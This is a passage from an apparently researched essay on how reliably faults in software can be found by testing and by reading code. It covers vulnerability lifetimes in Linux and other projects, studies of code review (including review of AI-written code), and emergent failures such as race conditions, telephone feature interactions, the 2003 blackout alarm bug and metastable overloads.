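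$$\int_0^\infty t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000. For it to have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, testers must first watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about eleven years, provided that the tests resembled real use and nobody changed the program in the meantime.

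Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed a fault after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount.

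A tester who already had strong reasons to trust the program would not need to run it for as long. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found none that shortened the time enough. The developer's record is one candidate, but if a company's last eight products all met the standard, similar reasoning gives only a 90 percent chance that the ninth will. For an explicit system, reading the text might provide the missing confidence, if people can reliably find the faults in it.

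### How long vulnerabilities stay in the code

The time between a fault's introduction and its repair is some evidence of whether they can. Most programmers keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change with its date. If researchers can identify the changes that introduced and fixed a fault, they can calculate how long it lasted.

It is usually easy to find when a vulnerability was fixed, but harder to find when it was introduced. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates this automatically. The method takes the lines that a fix altered, along with some of their neighbors, and averages the dates when each was last changed before the fix. In a test on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced, individual estimates were often wrong by more than two years, but the errors mostly canceled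 out, and the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long. The method is therefore useful for large groups of vulnerabilities but nearly useless for a single one.

The researchers collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and could work out lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years. Vulnerabilities in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, lasted about two years on average. Those in Linux lasted nearly five, and those in OpenSSL, which many programs use to encrypt internet traffic, lasted seven.

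The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after $t$ days is

$$S(t) = e^{-t/1501}$$

Half of the vulnerabilities are gone when $S(t)$ falls to one half, at $1501 \times \ln 2 \approx 1040$ days, or 2.8 years. The median in the data was close, at 1,078 days. For ten years the formula gives $e^{-3652/1501} \approx 0.09$, so about one vulnerability in eleven should last that long. In the data, a tenth lasted more than 9.6 years.

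An exponential distribution also implies that a vulnerability's age does not affect its chance of discovery. If the formula held exactly, a vulnerability would have about a 22 percent chance of being gone within the next year, whether it had been in the code for a week or for ten years. Alexopoulos and colleagues likewise consider their results consistent with random discovery, in which no type of vulnerability is harder to find than another within the same project.

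These lifetimes include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found. Those still hidden have no end date and cannot enter the average, so the true mean could be longer. The results also depend on which projects are studied. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) examined 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found that half survived for at least 511 days, less than half the median in the 11 projects. These vulnerabilities had still typically survived nine changes by developers. Each had also taken at least four changes, on average, to create, although the researchers' check suggested that about a third of the changes their method identified had not contributed. A reader who examined each change separately might not have seen the whole fault in any of them.

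### Bugs of all kinds in Linux

Vulnerabilities are a small and unusual group of faults. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026), an analysis that the venture capital firm Pebblebed published in January, covers bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a line to the commit message that begins with "Fixes:" and identifies the change that caused the bug. Qu collected 125,183 pairs, each a fix and the change that caused the bug, from 20 years of the kernel's history. That is about four for every thousand lines of code in the kernel today, although many of the faulty lines are no longer there.

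The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. About 13.5 percent lasted at least five years and 4.2 percent at least ten. Linux vulnerabilities last much longer, nearly five years on average. One likely reason is that developers catch many ordinary bugs soon after introducing them, often before the next release, and these bugs rarely receive an official vulnerability number. Only 158 of Qu's records have such a number.

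The "Fixes:" lines are also an incomplete record. They appear in only about 28 percent of the changes that mention a fix, and Qu thinks these tend to concern the more serious bugs. They also omit bugs that nobody has found yet, which distorts comparisons between years. Of the recorded bugs that date from 2022, developers fixed 69 percent within a year, compared with 54 percent for 2018 and 31 percent for 2014. Qu regards this as real progress, and some of it probably is. But the remaining bugs from 2022 will come to light over the next decade or two, and each will lower the 69 percent.

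For 2010 the figure is zero, probably because few developers were writing "Fixes:" lines at the time. They introduced more than a thousand bugs into the kernel that year and are unlikely to have fixed none of them within twelve months. If so, Qu's data would omit a bug introduced in March 2010 and fixed that June, but include one that lasted until 2020. This would also explain why the recorded bugs from 2010 have an average lifetime of 9.9 years.

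Averages can also mislead when developers start to clear a backlog, because fixing many old bugs raises the average lifetime even if the code isn't getting worse. Bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, longer than in the full data, because many of them were old. The AI tools that have found large numbers of faults in Linux in 2026 could raise the average further.

Qu also sorted the bugs by type. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two activities overlap in a particular way, lasted longest, at 5.1 years on average. Bugs in which the program follows a pointer that leads nowhere lasted 2.2 years. This seems to conflict with the finding by Alexopoulos and colleagues that, within a project, a vulnerability's type makes no difference to how long it lasts. In their Linux data, timing faults also had the longest average lifetime, but the differences between types were small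 enough to be due to chance. Qu had far more bugs, but identified their types only roughly, by searching for keywords in developers' descriptions.

### A leak that lasted nineteen years

One of the bugs in Qu's data was in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Netfilter keeps a table of current connections, and each entry has a usage counter. Code adds one to the counter when it starts using the entry and subtracts one when it finishes. When the counter reaches zero, the kernel can delete the entry and reuse the memory.

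If a program asks for a list of all connections, the kernel sends the table in batches. When a batch is full, the kernel has to remember the entry where it stopped. It also adds one to that entry's counter, so that nothing deletes the entry before the next batch. In simplified form, with friendlier names, the code looked like this:

```python
if batch_is_full:
    add_one_user(entry)
    resume_from = entry
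    stop_batch()
```

Sometimes a batch stops at the same entry where the previous batch stopped. The kernel has then already added one to the counter for this purpose. The code adds one again, but it will later subtract only one. The counter can never get back to zero, and the entry stays in memory for good. The repair was a single condition:

```python
if batch_is_full:
    if entry != previous_stop:
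        add_one_user(entry)
    resume_from = entry
    stop_batch()
```

The fault dates from August 2006. While fixing a deadlock that could leave the kernel stuck as it listed the table, a developer removed a line that subtracted one from a counter. Another developer added the missing condition in August 2025.

During those 19 years anyone could download the code, and every line did what it appeared to do. Reading the code one section at a time would not have revealed the error, because the error was a missing condition. To notice it, a reader had to know the rule about adding and subtracting, follow it from one batch to the next, and think of a batch that stops where it started.

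The failures were also easy to miss, because each one wasted a little memory and did no other immediate harm. Eventually the kernel could hang while shutting down a separate network environment, waiting for a counter that would never reach zero. Cloud services create and delete such environments all the time. The developer who fixed the fault could reproduce it by running a test script repeatedly for about 20 minutes on his machine. According to Qu, nobody had run that sequence of tests in two decades.

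### Whether many eyes make bugs shallow

Open-source programmers have a saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. The programmer Eric Raymond popularized it in the 1990s and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds. If it is right, the way to fix hidden faults in an explicit AI system is to publish the text and have many people read it.

Bugs do seem to be shorter-lived in code that gets more attention. In Qu's data, they lasted an average of 1.4 years in the code for graphics hardware and 1.1 years in BPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, both of which are heavily tested. They lasted about four years in the code for CAN, a network used in vehicles, and for SCTP, an uncommon way of sending data over the internet. But Qu credits much of the difference to fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers work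 whether or not the source code is readable, so this is weak evidence for the value of readers.

Comparisons between open and closed programs do not show a clear advantage for open ones. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a study that compared the open-source programs Apache and Mozilla with five commercial telecom projects. The open programs had fewer known faults per thousand lines of code before release and more afterward. That could simply mean open projects leave more of the testing to their users. A replication with an open-source version of Unix found fault densities comparable to those of commercial software.

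There is better evidence that code improves with age. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite one study in which modules reused from earlier products had fewer faults per thousand lines than new ones, and another in which fault density fell as a system matured. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed with the age of the surrounding code. The vulnerabilities were younger, and in Chromium the gap grew over the years. The two ages should be about the same if developers never cleaned up old code. The researchers suggest that some old parts of these programs have matured so much that few vulnerabilities remain.

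People may find few vulnerabilities in old code because they have stopped looking there. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that people search old code much more than even older code, but they did not measure this directly. They also found that, across all the projects, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year grew by about 43 days per year. They think it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them. If developers had been clearing out old vulnerabilities faster than they added new ones, the shape of the distribution of lifetimes should have changed as well, but it stayed exponential.

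Old faults can survive even sustained attention to one area of code. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016, but Alexopoulos and colleagues did not see the pattern they expected in Linux, where a batch of very old memory faults would be found and the average lifetime would then drop. In the kernel's code for USB devices, a researcher using a fuzzer reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team using a new technique then found more. Some of the faults had been there for over 13 years.

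Developers can also notice a fault without fully understanding it. In January 2024 a netfilter developer noticed that some code failed to check whether a set of lengths added up correctly. He couldn't make it crash, but he added a check anyway. A year later a security researcher found a way around the check, and developers had to fix the code again. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux vulnerability that someone removed by accident while tidying up the code. Nobody had recognized it as a security problem, and another developer put it back six months later.

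Cases like these suggest that faults can survive even in code that people have examined. The lifetime studies cannot establish how often careful readers miss a fault, because a version history records who changed a line but not who read it.

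## What reviewers find when they read code

In code review, people other than the author read code to find problems. Many large projects require it before they accept a change. Researchers can measure how often careful reviewers miss a fault by planting one in some code, asking programmers to review it, and counting how many report it. How well the results apply to ordinary practice depends on how programmers normally review code.

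### From inspection meetings to reviews of changes

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure from IBM that Fagan called inspection. About four people take part: a moderator (preferably from another project), the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each first studies the material alone, using lists of the kinds of errors found in recent inspections. At the meeting, one of them explains the program aloud in his own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They don't try to solve the problems during the meeting, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. Sessions last no more than two hours, since most teams find fewer errors after that. The author then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks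 the corrections.

For operating system code, Fagan suggested that reviewers prepare at about 125 lines an hour and cover about 150 lines an hour in the meeting. Besides the code, they had the design documents, and the designer was at the meeting to explain what he had meant. They counted any departure from the specification as an error.

Fagan reported that at the insurance company Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and six months of use revealed no more, so inspection had found 82 percent of the errors known by then. In a sample of IBM's software, inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors in later testing than code that colleagues had checked in less formal walk-throughs. Fagan was promoting his own method, but he warned that the results might not be representative.

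Inspections take a lot of time, and most organizations now use a lighter process. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe how it works at Microsoft. To change a program, a programmer uses a review tool to send the changed lines and a short description to a few colleagues. The colleagues read them when they have time, comment on particular lines, and either approve the change or ask for revisions. Nobody has to explain the code aloud or account for every branch. Reviewers also judge each change rather than the whole program, so every line of a system may have been reviewed without anyone having reviewed the system as a whole.

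### What most review comments are about

When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, 44 percent named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers had already sorted 570 comments from actual reviews, and only 78 (14 percent) concerned defects. Most of those were simple logical errors, such as a case the author had overlooked, and five were about security. Another 165 comments (29 percent) suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making the code more readable or deleting unused parts. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any fault that a reviewer pointed out once and the author fixed without replying.

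*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined 388 findings from nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software and 371 findings from 23 student reviews. About three quarters of the findings did not affect the program's visible behavior. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77 percent at the company and 85 percent among the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified over 1,400 changes that followed from reviews, reports the same ratio of about 75 to 25.

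These proportions don't measure how many faults the reviewers missed. In both groups that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, the programmers had already removed some of the faults that affect behavior by testing their code before the review. If a program had one such fault and twenty confusing names, a reviewer who found them all would still write mostly about names.

Even when reviewers' comments on clarity do little to find faults, they help keep a system readable, which makes local reading and tracing easier for auditors and other later readers. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that each compared a well-structured program with a badly structured one that did the same job. Fixing errors took 28 percent longer in the badly structured program in one experiment and 36 percent longer in the other.

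Microsoft's programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review is understanding the change, and that finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review. Some reviewers settle for easier work. One senior developer had often seen reviewers who "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues." Familiarity with the code also matters, and an outside auditor starts with none. In the survey, 91 percent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that people who know the files give different feedback, mainly because it goes deeper.

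### Flaws that survive a careful reading

Records of ordinary reviews show what reviewers noticed, but measuring what they missed takes an experiment with known flaws. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) cites an early experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No one found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

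Braz and colleagues recruited 146 participants online, most of them working software developers, and told them only that the research was about improving code review. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack on programs that build a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed. An attacker can type something that the database will treat as part of the command, and so obtain other people's records. The other 66 got a version that failed to check a quantity. A simplified example of such a flaw would be:

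```python
def take_vacation(employee, days):
    employee.days_left = employee.days_left - days
```

An employee who requests minus five days of leave ends up with five extra days. The line of code does exactly what it appears to do, but a check for negative numbers is missing. A missing check also caused the Linux memory leak that lasted 19 years. SQL injection also comes from failing to check what the user typed, but textbooks teach programmers to recognize it on sight.

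In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants (65 percent) found the SQL flaw. Only 14 of the 66 found the quantity flaw, which is 21 percent (the paper prints 18, but its own counts give 21). Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 more participants found the SQL flaw and 7 more found the quantity flaw. Sixty participants (41 percent) never found the vulnerability, including about two thirds of those with the quantity flaw.

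Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, and 76 participants found it. Eight people who missed the quantity flaw said they mistook that bug for the vulnerability. The participants were volunteers with no stake in the code, and a specialist auditor would probably have done better. Still, they had only about 140 lines to read, including every relevant one, and they knew by the end that something was wrong. A failure to read the right lines is therefore unlikely to be the only reason faults survive in large programs.

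### What the reader is looking for

Several participants said they missed the vulnerability because they were checking whether the code was correct or well written, and hadn't thought about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation with 150 people and a new 160-line piece of code that registered users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat.

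One group received no special instructions. The others were told that the researchers were interested in security problems, and they read a definition of a vulnerability. Two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven items chosen to fit the code. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

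| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives the last figure in the table as 61 percent, but 28 out of 41 is 68 percent, and the total of 80 people who found the MD5 flaw is correct only if the count of 28 is correct. The tailored checklist may therefore look slightly better than the printed percentage suggests. But 61 percent would be 25 people, a difference of three that could easily be chance, and Braz and colleagues found no significant benefit from either list.

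They summarize the effect of the instruction by saying that it made people eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of finding a flaw are the number of times people found it divided by the number of times they missed it. The 33 people without the instruction had 66 chances to find a flaw, and they found one 8 times and missed one 58 times. The other 117 had 234 chances, with 127 successes and 107 misses. The ratio of the odds is

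$$\frac{127/107}{8/58} \approx 8.6$$

while the ratio of the success rates, which is what most people mean by "times as likely", is

$$\frac{127/234}{8/66} \approx 4.5$$

Even 4.5 is a very large effect for a short instruction, given that everyone read the same code. The only person who found the logged password without being asked to think about security worked at a bank that warns its staff about this exact mistake. Others who had not been asked to think about security said they had concentrated on the code's structure, and one assumed that somebody else would assess its security.

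What readers find in a text therefore depends heavily on what they are looking for. This is a problem for auditors who want to predict how a system will behave, because they can look for security flaws only if they know that kind of flaw exists. If nobody has thought of a kind of fault yet, every reader is like the group that received no instruction, in which one person in 33 found the logged password.

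More than half of the people with the tailored checklist, which told them what to look for, still missed the logged password. Many of those who missed the use of MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognize it. The use of MD5 is explicit in the code, but readers have to know already that MD5 is unsafe. Two security engineers who piloted the experiment found both flaws before looking at the checklist, which suggests that readers with the right background could have done much better.

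### Faults that need a wider view

These experiments used short pieces of code that contained everything a reader needed. In a large program, the lines that make up a fault may be far apart. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews in Chromium OS, a Google operating system with more than 41.7 million lines of code. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for security terms, read the matches and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw. They also traced 239 flaws discovered later to 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved the faulty code.

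Reviewers caught some kinds of flaw much more often than others. They caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 cases in which a program failed to release a resource, such as memory, after using it. But they caught only 3 of 65 cases in which a program kept using a resource after releasing it, 8 of 66 mistakes in permissions, and 9 of 81 failures to check input.

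These shares can't be read as detection rates, because Paul and colleagues assembled the two groups by different methods, and a longer search through the comments would have added to one group without changing the other. The search may also have favored flaws that reviewers describe in standard terms, such as "overflow", but the contrast between types is too great for this to explain all of it. A reader can often see from a single function that it allocates memory and never frees it. To see that a program will use memory after freeing it, she has to know about every other part of the program that might still be using that memory. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws that are visible in a few lines and miss those that require wider context or a running program to see.

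Timing bugs are a partial exception. Reviewers caught 73 of the 83 race conditions, but race conditions survived longer than any other type of bug in Qu's Linux data. Both findings could be right if reviewers catch the obvious race conditions and the ones they miss are exceptionally hard to find.

Paul and colleagues also looked at which features of a review were associated with catching the flaw. The more directories a change touched, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw. They did better when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because they read bug fixes with more suspicion. Reviewers who had done more reviews missed more, although Braz and colleagues had found in 2021 that people did better if they reviewed code more often. The most experienced reviewers in Chromium OS may get the hardest changes, or have the least time for each one.

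### More time and more readers

Slower reading does help, up to a point. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that individual reviewers who went through code at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 hours for a program of a million lines:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ lines}}{200 \text{ lines per hour}} = 5{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

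Reading forty million lines of code, a little less than Chromium OS contains, would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. A four-person inspection at Fagan's pace for operating systems would take about 59 person-hours per thousand lines for preparation and the meeting, or some 1,300 person-years for the same amount of code.

A large company could divide the work among a thousand people, who could each read 40,000 lines in 200 hours, or about five weeks. But each person would read only a thousandth of the program, and would be poorly placed to notice the kinds of flaws that Chromium OS reviewers tended to miss, because the relevant lines may be in different people's shares.

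The alternative is to have several people read the same lines. Suppose that each reader has a 46 percent chance of finding a flaw, as with the logged password after the security instruction. If three people read independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.46)^3 \approx 0.84$$

Without the instruction, only one person in 33 found that flaw. At that rate, three readers would have about a 9 percent chance of finding it, and it would take about 60 to match the three who knew what to look for. The figure of 60 is very rough because it is based on so few successes, but it suggests that telling reviewers what to look for can take much less effort than adding readers.

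The 84 percent figure is reasonable for one particular flaw and three readers chosen at random from the experiment's participants. It is too optimistic as a forecast for a whole program, because flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a program's flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reader finds 90 percent of the easy ones and 2 percent of the hard ones. A single reader still finds 46 percent overall. Three readers together find nearly all the easy flaws but only about 6 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 53 percent, because the second and third readers mostly find flaws that the first already found.

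Colleagues are also less independent than strangers. They may share habits and gaps in knowledge, and a reviewer who knows that two others will read the code may read it less carefully. In Chromium OS, Paul and colleagues found that the number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether a flaw was caught, but an earlier study of the Chromium browser found some initial evidence that reviews by more than two people catch more security problems. Extra readers probably help, but much less than the formula implies.

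### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Reviewers increasingly read code by AI agents, which propose changes much as human programmers do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes by agents and humans within the same projects. Among reviewed changes, people alone reviewed 8 percent of those by agents and 25 percent of those by humans. AI systems alone reviewed 58 percent of the agents' changes and 53 percent of the humans'. In many cases, then, there is no record that a person read the code, whether an agent or a human wrote it.

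Human reviewers seem to step in less often when an agent wrote the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' changes than of humans' changes, and the typical change received no comments on specific lines. When people do get involved, review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

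Two experiments tested whether people read code differently when they believe AI produced it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The participants looked at the labeled code for longer, by up to 60 percent where it was complex. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they were no more thorough.

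For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code. A note saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code as slightly less readable, less secure and lower in quality when they thought a junior programmer had written it. Some participants left no comments on code that contained planted bugs, so the researchers started requiring at least one comment. Neither experiment reports how many planted bugs people found, so they are evidence about attention and judgment but can't settle whether reviewers miss more bugs in AI-written code.

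Two smaller studies looked at programmers who check an AI assistant's code as they work with it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One noticed that the code accepted a user's claimed identity without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there was anything else to worry about. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew in advance that the researchers would judge the security of their code. None produced a fully secure program, with or without AI, and many didn't realize their finished code was insecure. A general instruction to think about security evidently has limited effect when people lack the specific knowledge they need.

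### What review still achieves

There is good evidence that code review lowers fault rates in practice, whatever happens in experiments with planted flaws. Besides the figures from Fagan and from Kemerer and Paulk, there is a well-known estimate, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, that reviews catch 60 percent of a product's defects. On security, Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than three thousand open-source projects that concluded that code review reduces the number of security bugs, but they also cite research on Chromium that contradicts the idea that more reviews and reviewers make software safer. Comparisons between projects are hard to interpret, because a team that insists on reviews may also write and test its code more carefully. All of these studies also concern honest mistakes, and code written to mislead its readers could well be harder to judge.

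The benefits of review are compatible with the experimental results. Suppose that a program of a million lines starts with 5 faults per thousand lines, and reviewers catch 60 percent of them. That removes 3,000 faults, which makes the review well worth doing for the program's users. The 2,000 that remain probably include a larger share of faults that are hard to see by reading, because reviewers have already missed them. An auditor who rereads the same lines with the same knowledge and questions should expect to do worse than the first reviewers.

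## Behavior that arises between readable parts

Rereading a program line by line helps only if one of the lines is wrong. Some failures come from how the parts interact, even when each part works as intended.

In emergent behavior, such as the shop's repeated discount, each part does what its text specifies, but no part's text describes what the whole system does. The mistake in `order.total > 100`, by contrast, is a local fault because it is in a single line.

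Emergent behavior is also different from surprising behavior. A customer may be surprised that staff get the members' discount, but that rule is in the third line of the function. Emergent behavior can be unsurprising, as when many people's bids set the final price in an online auction.

Whether a failure counts as a local fault depends partly on the specification. If the shop's specification required the checkout page to apply the discount only once per order, the code that applies it again would contain a local fault. People often write such a requirement only after something has gone wrong.

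### Two threads and one counter

A very small example needs only three lines. A thread is a sequence of steps that a computer carries out alongside other sequences. Suppose the shop's website gives each customer a thread, and each thread runs these lines when its customer completes an order:

```python
seen = shop.orders_today
seen = seen + 1
shop.orders_today = seen
```

The thread loads the shared counter, adds one to its own copy, and stores the result. Each thread has its own `seen`, but they all share `shop.orders_today`. If Ana and Ben complete their orders at almost the same moment, and the counter stands at 7, this can happen:

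| Step | Thread | Action | Shared counter afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's | loads 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Ben's | loads 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Ana's | adds one to its copy, making 8 | 7 |
| 4 | Ana's | stores 8 | 8 |
| 5 | Ben's | adds one to its copy, making 8 | 8 |
| 6 | Ben's | stores 8 | 8 |

The shop has received two orders and counted one. Each thread's three steps stay in sequence, so choosing which three of the six positions belong to Ana's thread fixes the whole order. The number of possible orders is

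$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

The total is right only if one thread finishes, storing its result, before the other starts by loading the counter. That happens in 2 of the 20 possible sequences. In the other 18, the shop fails to count one of its orders.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which activity reaches a certain step first. The count would be wrong far less than 90 percent of the time, because the three steps take a tiny fraction of a second and two customers would rarely overlap. The shop could run the code for months without an error, which is one reason race conditions can stay hidden for so long.

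The three lines are correct whenever one thread runs alone, but the program has no rule that stops another thread from using the counter between the load and the store. An auditor who reads the lines will find no error in them, and has to imagine a second thread running them at the same time to notice the missing rule.

Checking every order by hand soon becomes impossible. Three threads that each run these lines once can interleave in 1,680 ways, and only 6 give the right total. Two threads with 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

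### Telephone features that interfere with each other

Interactions also multiply with the number of parts. A system with $n$ parts has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs of parts, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 1,000 parts make 499,500. Most pairs in a real program have nothing to do with each other, but an auditor needs some reason to rule them out.

Telephone companies met this problem early. Computer-controlled switches, which arrived in the 1960s, let them sell optional features such as call forwarding, which customers could combine as they liked. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings, because Do Not Disturb does not cover forwarded calls. Each feature works properly on its own. Zave, who worked at AT&T, calls such interactions implicit in the way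 features combine, and therefore hard to understand.

Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common telephone features. Engineers had specified 37 interactions between them, involving 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling, for example, both use a brief press of the phone's hook. During a call, that press could mean "answer the new caller" or "add another person," so the network usually switches one feature off while the other is active.

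Engineers had already found these 37 interactions and written down what should happen in each, so people can manage interactions if they do this extra work. Telephone features are also unusually prone to interfere with each other because they all modify the same basic service. Two modules picked at random from Linux would be much less likely to affect each other. But Griffeth counted only pairs, and eight features also form 56 groups of three.

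Designers also cannot forbid all interactions, because some are useful. Zave gives the example of a doctor who calls a patient from home, using a feature that displays his professional number. If the patient calls back later, a second feature finds the doctor wherever he is, and the call needs both features to reach him.

### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. Early that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working without any sign of trouble. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and shut down. The operators saw no alarms, so they assumed nothing was wrong and discounted phone calls warning them of problems.

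The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that GE Energy, which made the software, traced the failure to two processes (programs running at the same time) that needed the same data structure. A coding error in one process let both write to the structure at once, within a window of milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

About half a dozen GE workers, the power company and outside consultants investigated the failure. They had the source code and knew roughly when the failure had happened, but they still took about eight weeks to find the fault. They went through the alarm software's roughly one million lines of code, and to reproduce the failure they had to insert delays into the code while feeding it alarms. The fault was unusually hard to trace because the code could run its steps in many orders, and the investigators didn't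 know which order had led to the failure.

GE said that the software had run at its customers' sites for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without triggering the fault. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record would justify only an even chance of running another three million hours without failure. Mike Unum, a manager at GE, doubted that more testing would have revealed the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for neglecting a large body of research on robust software. GE's method of reproducing the failure gives Neumann's criticism some support, because engineers can also insert delays before a product goes on sale, although they would have to guess where to put them.

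The original error was at least partly local. If the design allowed only one process to write at a time, one process broke that rule, and a reader who knew the rule could have caught it. But the failure spread through parts that worked as designed. Unprocessed alarms piled up until the server running the alarm program failed. The system then switched to a backup server, as it should have, and moved everything there, including the stalled alarm program. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

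Software only partly explains the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry body responsible for grid reliability, attributes it to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations, including their failure to keep trees from growing too tall. The report warns against blaming things like a failed alarm processor or a tree.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

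Websites slow down when too many people use them at once and usually recover when the crowd leaves. In a metastable failure, the overload continues after its trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on years of running large systems.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a metastable failure in a model of fewer than 30 lines. A server can answer 35 requests per time step. A retrier passes on customers' requests, normally 30 per step, and resends any request the server has not answered after four steps.

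Suppose demand doubles to 60 requests per step. The server falls behind by 25 requests per step, so a surge lasting three steps leaves a queue of 75. When demand returns to normal, the server has a spare capacity of 5 requests per step and clears the queue in 15 steps.

If the surge lasts ten steps, the queue grows past 140 requests, which is four steps' work for the server. From then on, each new request waits more than four steps, so the retrier sends it at least twice. Even after demand falls back to 30, the server receives at least

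$$30 + 30 = 60 > 35$$

requests per step, and the queue keeps growing. The server spends more and more of its time answering requests that it has already answered.

The same program, with the same 30 customers' requests per step, can therefore run smoothly or fail indefinitely, depending on how long the queue already is. An auditor who knows the code and the present demand cannot predict how the system will behave without also knowing its recent history.

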